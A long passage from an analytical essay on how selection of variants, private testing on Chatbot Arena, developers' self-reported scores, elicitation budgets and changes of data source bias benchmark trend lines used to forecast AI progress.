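If developers always test the same number of variants, every frontier score is too high by a similar amount, which raises the trend line but barely changes its slope. The amount varies slightly because *s* depends on the score. With ten equally good variants and 500 tasks, the inflation is 0.14 logits at a true score of 50% and 0.17 logits at 80%. These two scores are 1.39 logits apart, so the slope changes by about 2%.

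A growing *N* creates a slope of its own. Suppose that true ability stays at 80% while the number of variants tested rises fivefold each year:

| Year | Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 84.6 |

A forecaster would wrongly conclude that there had been 4.6 points of progress in three years and that progress was slowing, since the yearly gains fall from 2.1 to 1.1 points. The gains shrink because *m_N* grows more slowly as *N* rises.

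A series of record scores has a similar problem even if every developer tests only one model. Each new value is the larger of the old record and the latest score:

$$R_t = \max(R_{t-1},\, Y_t)$$

The series of best scores can fall only if someone corrects or deletes an entry. It keeps a lucky score until another model beats it and leaves out unlucky ones. If a new, equally good model took the 500-task test each month, the record would average 2.9 points above the models' true score after one year and 3.8 points above it after three. About three models would set a record in the first year, counting the first model, and about one more would do so over the next two years. The chart would look like rapid early progress followed by a plateau.

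A lucky record score can also hide real progress, because a slightly better model that scores just below it adds no point to the frontier fit. This may have happened with Claude Fable 5, which scored just below the record on Terminal-Bench.

How much this matters depends on how fast the models are really improving. The best public result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified was 62.2% in early 2025, and the leaders had 79.2% in February 2026. Luck worth about a point cannot explain that 17-point rise. Individual rises are much less certain. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and Xu and colleagues found that seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, their estimate of how much the current leaders' scores are overstated. This bias should therefore have little effect on a forecast based on the whole year, but it could mislead one that infers a speed-up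 or slowdown from the last few records.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers selecting scores before publication comes from the voting site Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million comparisons from the site, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under code names and published only the score of the version they preferred.

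To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The comparisons also came from the months just before Meta released Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was.

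Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. In an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

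Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. They do, and with margins of about 20 points each, a gap of 17 points is roughly what chance would produce. But a developer who can publish the better of two ratings benefits from this variation. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance alone.

The main dispute is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and in their summary of findings they report a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 10 variants, while in the main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. Arena ran its own simulation with real data from the site and found a gain of about 11 points from luck after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

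The expected-maximum formula helps to settle this. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6.3 rating points. For 50 variants, the formula multiplies this error by 2.25, which gives a gain of 14 points, close to Arena's figure. For 27 variants, the gain would be about 13 points. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, their ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points, and to gain 50 points from 20 variants, they would need a standard deviation of 27. Both are much larger than the error from voting alone, so most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, likewise says that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed.

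Arena sees nothing wrong with developers choosing the best of several variants that really differ, because it considers helping them find their best model part of a benchmark's job. That is a good answer for someone choosing a chatbot, but a forecaster needs to know what the chosen variant is better at, because a developer can select for whatever Arena's voters like.

### Unequal data and the 112% gain

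Developers also receive data when their models appear on the site, because users' prompts pass through their systems. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka. In a sample from Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

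To test whether Arena data help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
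| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. MMLU scores fell slightly, so training on Arena data made the model better at Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen in live voting. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the live Arena's, but that correlation comes from existing models and could weaken once developers train for one of the tests. The gain would be worth about 200 rating points if human voters judged the answers as GPT-4o did, but the experiment included no human voters.

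Arena also disputed the claims of unfairness. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that every developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, and said the study had put it at 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only downloadable weights (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%.

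Retiring old models can also distort the rankings. The study found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. Ratings are calculated as if a model's old results still describe its strength. In a simulation with four models, retiring one before a shift in the mix of prompts changed how the other three ranked. Forecasters who compare models from different years depend on results that link old models to new ones.

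### What Arena changed

The first change followed an episode with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had entered a version on the leaderboard that differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its rules. A forecast that used the original rating would have included a model not publicly available.

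After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a "provisional" mark for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind its ratings. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" tag for every model that had been tested anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants.

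New votes remove the effect of early luck entirely only if the old votes are discarded. If the old votes stay in the average, an inflation of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 more. Arena has discarded old votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1.

Singh and colleagues' two most urgent recommendations were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer may test, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither. The rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allow multiple variants and state no limit beyond the system's capacity, and results for unreleased models still go only to their developers. One new rule addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring developers who want a leaderboard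 score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it differs.

### From Arena ratings to forecasts

Private testing can affect forecasts even for benchmarks that don't use votes. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, used Arena ratings to forecast scores on SWE-Bench and Cybench. Their fitted line rises by 77 points a year, so if all seven record ratings in their data were 11 points too high, the line would reach any given rating about seven weeks early. If the ratings were 50 points too high, it would do so about eight months early.

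The second step of their method, which predicts scores from ratings, partly corrects this. A model with an inflated rating solves fewer tasks than expected for its rating, which lowers the fitted curve. If every model's rating were too high by the same amount, the lower curve would exactly offset the inflated ratings and the forecast would not change.

The forecast is therefore sensitive to uneven inflation, especially if it has grown over time. If inflation had grown from 0 to 11 points over the 14 months when the six newest record-setters appeared, it would account for about 9 of the 67 points a year that their ratings rise. Inflation that starts after the data end is worse, because the second step cannot correct for it. If developers later began to train heavily on Arena prompts, ratings would rise faster than scores on other benchmarks, and the old curve would predict higher scores than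 the models reach.

### Choosing the best setting for each model

Selection can also take place among a single model's scores on the same benchmark, since many models now have several levels of thinking effort and several companies may offer the same model. For its index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score on each benchmark, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so it does not pick the best of several versions released months apart.

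Keeping only the best score is reasonable if the question is what a model can do. A poor result at low effort is little evidence of that, and averaging it with a good one would describe neither setting. Real differences between settings are also often much larger than the noise. If three settings have true scores of 60%, 70% and 78% on a 500-task test, the third almost always scores highest, and luck adds almost nothing to the best score.

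Luck affects the best score when the settings are equally good, as they should be when several companies run the same model correctly. Taking the best of five such results could add up to two points at a true score of 78%, though less if most of the error comes from the tasks, which all five share. Models with many results gain more than models with one, which can distort a trend. Recent models often have more effort levels, which would make the trend steeper, but older models have had more time to collect attempts with different scaffolds, which would flatten it. A model's highest scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, so together they can describe performance that no user gets from one setting at one price.

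A forecaster can remove most of the effect of luck by choosing the setting before looking at the scores, for example by always using the highest effort level. This is somewhat less accurate when the highest level is not the best one, and it does not work for models that nobody has tested at that level.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The new score is unbiased no matter how many variants were tested, as long as the tester publishes it regardless of the result. Repeating the same tasks removes only the luck that varies between runs, not the luck of which tasks were selected. Fresh votes are easy to collect on Arena, but new benchmark tasks are expensive. Splitting an existing test, with one half for choosing the winner and the other for scoring it, avoids that expense but makes the scores less precise. With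 250 tasks instead of 500, the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points.

A larger test reduces the bias, but halving the inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks, or 2,000 instead of 500. Limiting the number of variants takes the benchmark's operators much less work. With the limit of three that Singh and colleagues suggest, luck would add 0.85*s* to the best score, compared with 2.0*s* for 27 variants.

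Forecasters who can do neither can shrink extreme scores towards the average of comparable models:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average} + \frac{u^2}{u^2+s^2}\,(\text{score} - \text{average})$$

If comparable models average 75%, the best scores 80%, and real differences between models are as large as the errors in their scores, the corrected score is 77.5%. This correction needs no new tests, but the forecaster has to decide which models are comparable and estimate how much they really differ. It also lowers the score of a model that really is exceptional, which could delay recognition of a real jump. The correction by Xu and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. In their example with a 10-point gap between two models, it subtracted about 0.18 points from the winner's score, although that score was inflated by less than 0.01 points.

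Another option is to stop fitting the record. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit an S-curve to the 98th percentile of all models' scores at each level of training computation. Their procedure penalizes each miss according to its direction:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.98\,r & \text{if the model scores above the curve} \\ 0.02\,|r| & \text{if it scores below} \end{cases}$$

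Here *r* is the distance between a model's score and the curve. The penalty for a model above the curve is 49 times the penalty for one equally far below, so about 2% of models end up above the fitted curve.

One reason for this choice is that the expected maximum score rises with the number of models even when their quality stays the same, while a percentile does not. Percentiles are also less sensitive to freak results, which stay permanently in a series of record scores. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but an isolated jump of this size suggests leaked questions or tuning to the test.

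The curves also fit newer models reasonably well. When the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics, more models than intended scored above the curve in the earliest comparison, because newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

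A high percentile removes the false slope without fully correcting the level. If all models were equally good, the 98th percentile of their scores would still be about two standard errors above the true score, but it would stay there however many models appeared. It also depends on which models are in the data, so adding many mediocre ones would lower it. By design, it leaves out the top 2%, which may include the model that matters most to someone worried about dangerous capabilities. Above all, the method needs many models. Zhang and colleagues had about 7,000, nearly all with downloadable weights. Among the 17 models that Pimpale and colleagues tested on agent benchmarks, the 98th percentile would be almost the same as the record.

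## Scores that developers report about their own models

Percentiles and larger tests reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot correct for how a tester sets up a test. For a new model, the tester is usually its developer, who chooses the benchmark, scaffold, thinking effort, number of attempts, treatment of failed runs and the competing models shown for comparison. Each choice can be reasonable and still move the result by several points.

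### How a number gets into a launch table

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% the next day. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's reported lead therefore went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6.

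OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made the fixes to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. Some of the changes favored its rivals. Two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark. An engineer at Snorkel AI told Forlini that such late changes are common because test settings are still changing in the days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what they had changed.

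Thinking effort is one of those settings. A note on the announcement read "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so each number is the best of several. OpenAI raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then considered going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from an effort level that customers cannot buy.

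Two scores on the same benchmark may not share a scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also ran ExploitBench for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and gave GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 40.7%. CAISI counted how many of 16 steps towards a working attack each model achieved on 41 software flaws, and it switched off the outer layer of safeguards that might have blocked the model. A chart that combined CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol would appear to show a sharp drop in hacking ability.

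The scaffold often matters more than the effort level. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The software interface through which a tester reaches the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between its own interface and a standard one. Outside testers have to find out by trial and error which interface suits a model, something its developer already knows.

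Developers also differ in how they treat tasks that fail to run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, although Anthropic used all 500 for later models. If a model solved 75% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6%, if it failthe 23 missing tasks, to 76.2%, if it solved them. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks and estimates that this changes GPT-5 Mini's score by a tenth of a percentage point.

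The number of attempts can have a far larger effect. A model that solves a task 10% of the time scores an average of 10% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts.

The developer usually takes its rivals' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini, so a single row of the table can compare one model at its best setting with others that someone else tested differently. Model cards should let readers check such details, but two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was meaningful. The standard error of a 4.2% rate is about 2 percentage points with 100 questions, almost as large as the change, but less than half a point with 2,000.

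### Which benchmarks developers choose

The choice of benchmarks determines which trends a forecaster can follow. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

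These percentages count each benchmark once, however often developers used it, so they understate how common the popular tests are. The mathematics competition AIME 2025 was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A forecaster who relied on announcements alone would have no data from more than half of the releases, even for AIME 2025.

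Developers also attach different labels to the same test. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Anyone who averages the "reasoning" results from several announcements is therefore averaging a different mix of tests for each developer.

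Across all these benchmarks, 43.9% of authors work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%. Baack and colleagues read this as a shift towards industry, but part of it may come from timing. A company can use its new benchmark in its next announcement, while a university's benchmark first has to become known. The newest benchmarks in any year would therefore lean towards industry even without a long-term shift, and distinguishing the two explanations would take data from more than one year.

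Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. In these cases the developer designs the tasks as well as the protocol. Such benchmarks can still be useful, and OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified became a standard test across the industry. But a developer can also introduce a benchmark and later call for its replacement. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because contamination of the older test was increasing.

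The survey covers announcements but not model cards, which often contain many more results. For example, none of the highlighted benchmarks tested for bias or resistance to misuse, because developers usually report those results only in model cards. The share of benchmarks used by only one developer could be quite different in the cards.

### What independent re-runs found

The best-known disagreement concerns o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. OpenAI announced a score just above 25% when it demonstrated the model in December 2024, at a time when models such as GPT-4 scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025).

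OpenAI tested o3 on an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible causes: a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI, more computation, or the change of problems. OpenAI attributed the gap to changes in the model itself. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview on its ARC-AGI tests, which supports OpenAI's account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

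A change of model probably doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the smaller o3-mini shows a similar one. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11% in its own run.

The choice between the two o3 scores greatly affects a frontier fit because they are 1.1 logits apart, which is more than nine months of progress on the curve in the hand-worked example. The December score also enters the data four months earlier. Using it makes progress look like a sudden jump followed by a stall, since released models then took time to match a demonstration that nobody outside OpenAI could repeat.

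More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in that series. Forlini notes that when the ARC Prize Foundation re-ran the test, the model scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the foundation's standard one. Both results are valid, but a forecaster comparing Astra with earlier models has to know which scaffold those models used. Fitting a trend in log-odds also magnifies small differences near 100%. A draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, only 1.4 points below the final figure, but the gap is almost five logits, which is larger than the step from 10% to 90%.

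| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Re-run | Known or possible differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% | model version, scaffold, computation, problems |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | scaffold, computation, problems |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 99.9% or 63% | scaffold |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | within the margin of error |
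| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | within the margin of error |

The last two rows come from a comparison by Epoch AI. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and checked the published GPQA Diamond score against its own. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The comparison could detect only large errors. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so a developer's figure had to differ from Epoch AI's by about four to six points for the difference to be statistically significant. For Mistral Large, the comparison used a third party's score that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That average has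 a standard error of about one point, so it is as consistent with honest reporting as with a small upward bias. A constant bias of that size would raise a trend line without changing its slope.

GPQA Diamond also leaves testers few choices. It has 198 multiple-choice questions and needs no tools. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Agreement between testers on such a test is weak evidence that they would agree on FrontierMath or Terminal-Bench, where scores depend heavily on the scaffold and the budget.

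### Tests in which a low score is good news

Developers benefit from high scores in the tables they publish at launch. But in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a low score makes it easier to release the model without stronger safeguards. A low score also takes less work to get, because good elicitation is slow and expensive, so developers can understate these capabilities without acting in bad faith.

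Some of the documented gaps are very large. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, where METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 0.24, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

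Critics picked these cases because they are extreme, so the cases show how large the problem can be but not how common it is. The critics also object that companies rarely explain what result would have changed their verdict. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but did not explain how it concluded that the model was still below the company's threshold for high risk. Outside forecasters cannot predict when a model will cross a danger threshold if only the company knows which score corresponds to it, even if they can predict the scores perfectly.

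In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much one part of elicitation, computing time, can change a score. They ran six models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold. They gave each model far more tokens than most testers allow and let it submit new answers after its first one. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

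| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Points gained beyond the usual limit | Points gained from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
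| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains in the last two columns overlap and cannot be added together, because models use some of the extra tokens for new answers. Resubmission also looks better here than it would in practice, because on most of the benchmarks a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not tell which one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered most results. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems.

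The effect of a budget on a trend depends on whether newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as budgets grew, while later ones generally kept gaining. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 60% with ample budgets, and a tight budget lowers those scores by 3 and 12 points. Under the tight budget, scores rise from 37% to 48%, a gain of 11 points instead of 20, so a forecaster who saw only those scores would underestimate the slope.

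Limiting the number of attempts has the opposite effect. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. Allowing only one attempt therefore lowers older models' scores more and makes the trend too steep. The evidence is thin, with six models per benchmark, but it suggests that "weak elicitation" does not always flatten a trend. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores for a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at equal budgets.

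### What a change of source does to a trend

Forecasters often have to combine sources, for example when a leaderboard stops testing new models and only the developers' own scores remain. Suppose the models' dates are spread evenly over *T* years, and the source changes halfway through to one that reads *b* points higher. The error *f* is then 0 in the first half and *b* in the second. Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, turns this step into extra slope:

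$$\text{added slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = \frac{bT/8}{T^2/12} = \frac{1.5\,b}{T}$$

If the difference is 5 points and the period is two years, the fitted line rises by an extra 3.75 points a year. Over the two years, an error of 5 points produces 7.5 points of false progress, because a straight line can fit a step only by tilting. Two years after the data end, the forecast is 8.75 points too high, even compared with the higher scores from the new source.

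A switch after a fraction *q* of the period adds 6*q*(1 − *q*)*b*/*T* to the slope, so a switch near either end adds less than one in the middle. In the same example, a switch after 90% of the period adds only 1.35 points a year. The factor of 1.5 applies when there are many models, and it falls to 1.2 with only four evenly spaced ones.

Real sources can differ by more than 5 points, as they do for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Switching from the source of its lowest score to the source of its highest halfway through a two-year period would add more than 7 points a year to the measured trend. By the same formula, switching from developers' scores to lower independent ones would flatten the trend.

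A forecaster can estimate the step along with the slope by adding a term to the fit that equals 0 for the old source and 1 for the new one. This removes the bias, but when the switch comes halfway, the step and the date have a correlation of 0.87, which doubles the standard error of the slope. A better method is to estimate *b* from models that both sources have tested and subtract it, ideally on the scale used for the fit.

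The protocol can also change within one source. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit for FrontierMath tenfold because models were exceeding it increasingly often, and it re-ran only some recent, strong models. The old scores remain usable for models that had rarely reached the limit, but they understate the performance of the others. Epoch AI was more cautious with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. A new scaffold and higher limits raised scores significantly, so it re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default chart. This avoids a false jump in scores but shortens the series.

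### Re-runs under one protocol

The most thorough solution is for one tester to run every model the same way. CAISI (2026) did this when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with US rivals. It gave all the models the same simple agent scaffold and fixed a token budget for each agent benchmark. It chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for general settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

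DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference does not come from inflated scores on shared tests, as CAISI's results for seven of the benchmarks suggest:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
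| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro keeps up on science and mathematics but falls behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. Its developers may have tuned it to well-known benchmarks, or it may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. Contamination alone cannot explain the pattern, because the hacking test is public too. Even if every score were correct, a forecaster using one set of benchmarks would predict that Chinese models will reach a given level about six months earlier or later than a forecaster using the other.

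CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Its developer, Z.ai, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

A shared protocol still favors some models over others. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' results, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The Center for AI Safety's shared scaffold for SWE-Bench Pro gives models only a terminal and no specialized tools. Scores from such a setup may not show what the best model achieves in the product its developer built for it. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on some benchmarks, a fixed budget holds back newer models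 more than older ones.

Testing a model soon after its release can introduce errors. Independent testers want to publish quickly, but the companies that host a new open-weight model often still have faults in their systems. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned empty ones, and the problems were worse for newer models. Its early run of Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems scored 2%, but 8 of the 48 problems had hit connection errors, and most of these would have counted as wrong. If such errors lower the newest scores first, they can make a trend appear to slow down at the end. Quick tests may also cover too little. In a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI had to estimate overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

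Re-running a benchmark does not fix its flaws. If a model has seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, an independent tester will get the same inflated score as the developer. Faulty questions also affect both scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, more than a year after its re-run of o3.

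## Models and results that are missing from the public record

Most combinations of model and benchmark have no published score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tests whether known scores can predict unknown ones, using a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In May 2026, the table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained a score.

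### A mostly empty table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They read each model's launch post, system card, technical report and page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These documents usually compare the model with rivals, so they added the rivals to their list and repeated the search until they found no new names. Then they filled gaps using six leaderboards, including those of Epoch AI and Terminal-Bench. A model therefore gets into the table mainly because a developer chose to compare its own model with it.

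When sources gave different scores for the same cell, the launch post took precedence, followed by the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and finally the leaderboards. Among equally ranked sources, the newest took precedence. A score from launch material therefore replaces an independent re-run whenever both exist, so any upward bias in self-reported scores carries over into the table. The published data include the rejected values, so anyone can repeat the analysis with the order reversed.

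The paper gives the share of scores from outside the model's own developer as roughly half in one place and about a fifth in another, so it is unclear how many are self-reported. Scores that one developer published for another's model might explain part of the difference.

To get a denser table, the researchers merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight.

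| Version of the table | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, everything | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| May 2026, at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| May 2026, at least 15 per model and 16 per benchmark | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| August 2026, everything | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| August 2026, at least 15 per model and 8 per benchmark | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |

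Requiring 20 scores per model and 16 per benchmark would have left no table at all.

Between May and August the number of scores almost doubled, but the number of benchmarks more than doubled, so a larger share of the table was empty. The average number of scores per model rose from 24 to 31, while the average number of models per benchmark fell from 14 to 12. This gives someone comparing two current models more data, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs a long series of scores on one benchmark.

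A larger collection has the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which cover fewer than 3% of the possible model and benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of the pairs that have a result, only one party reported it, so a forecaster has no other party's score to compare it with. Where several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Those cases may not be typical, since people are more likely to re-test popular models and surprising scores.

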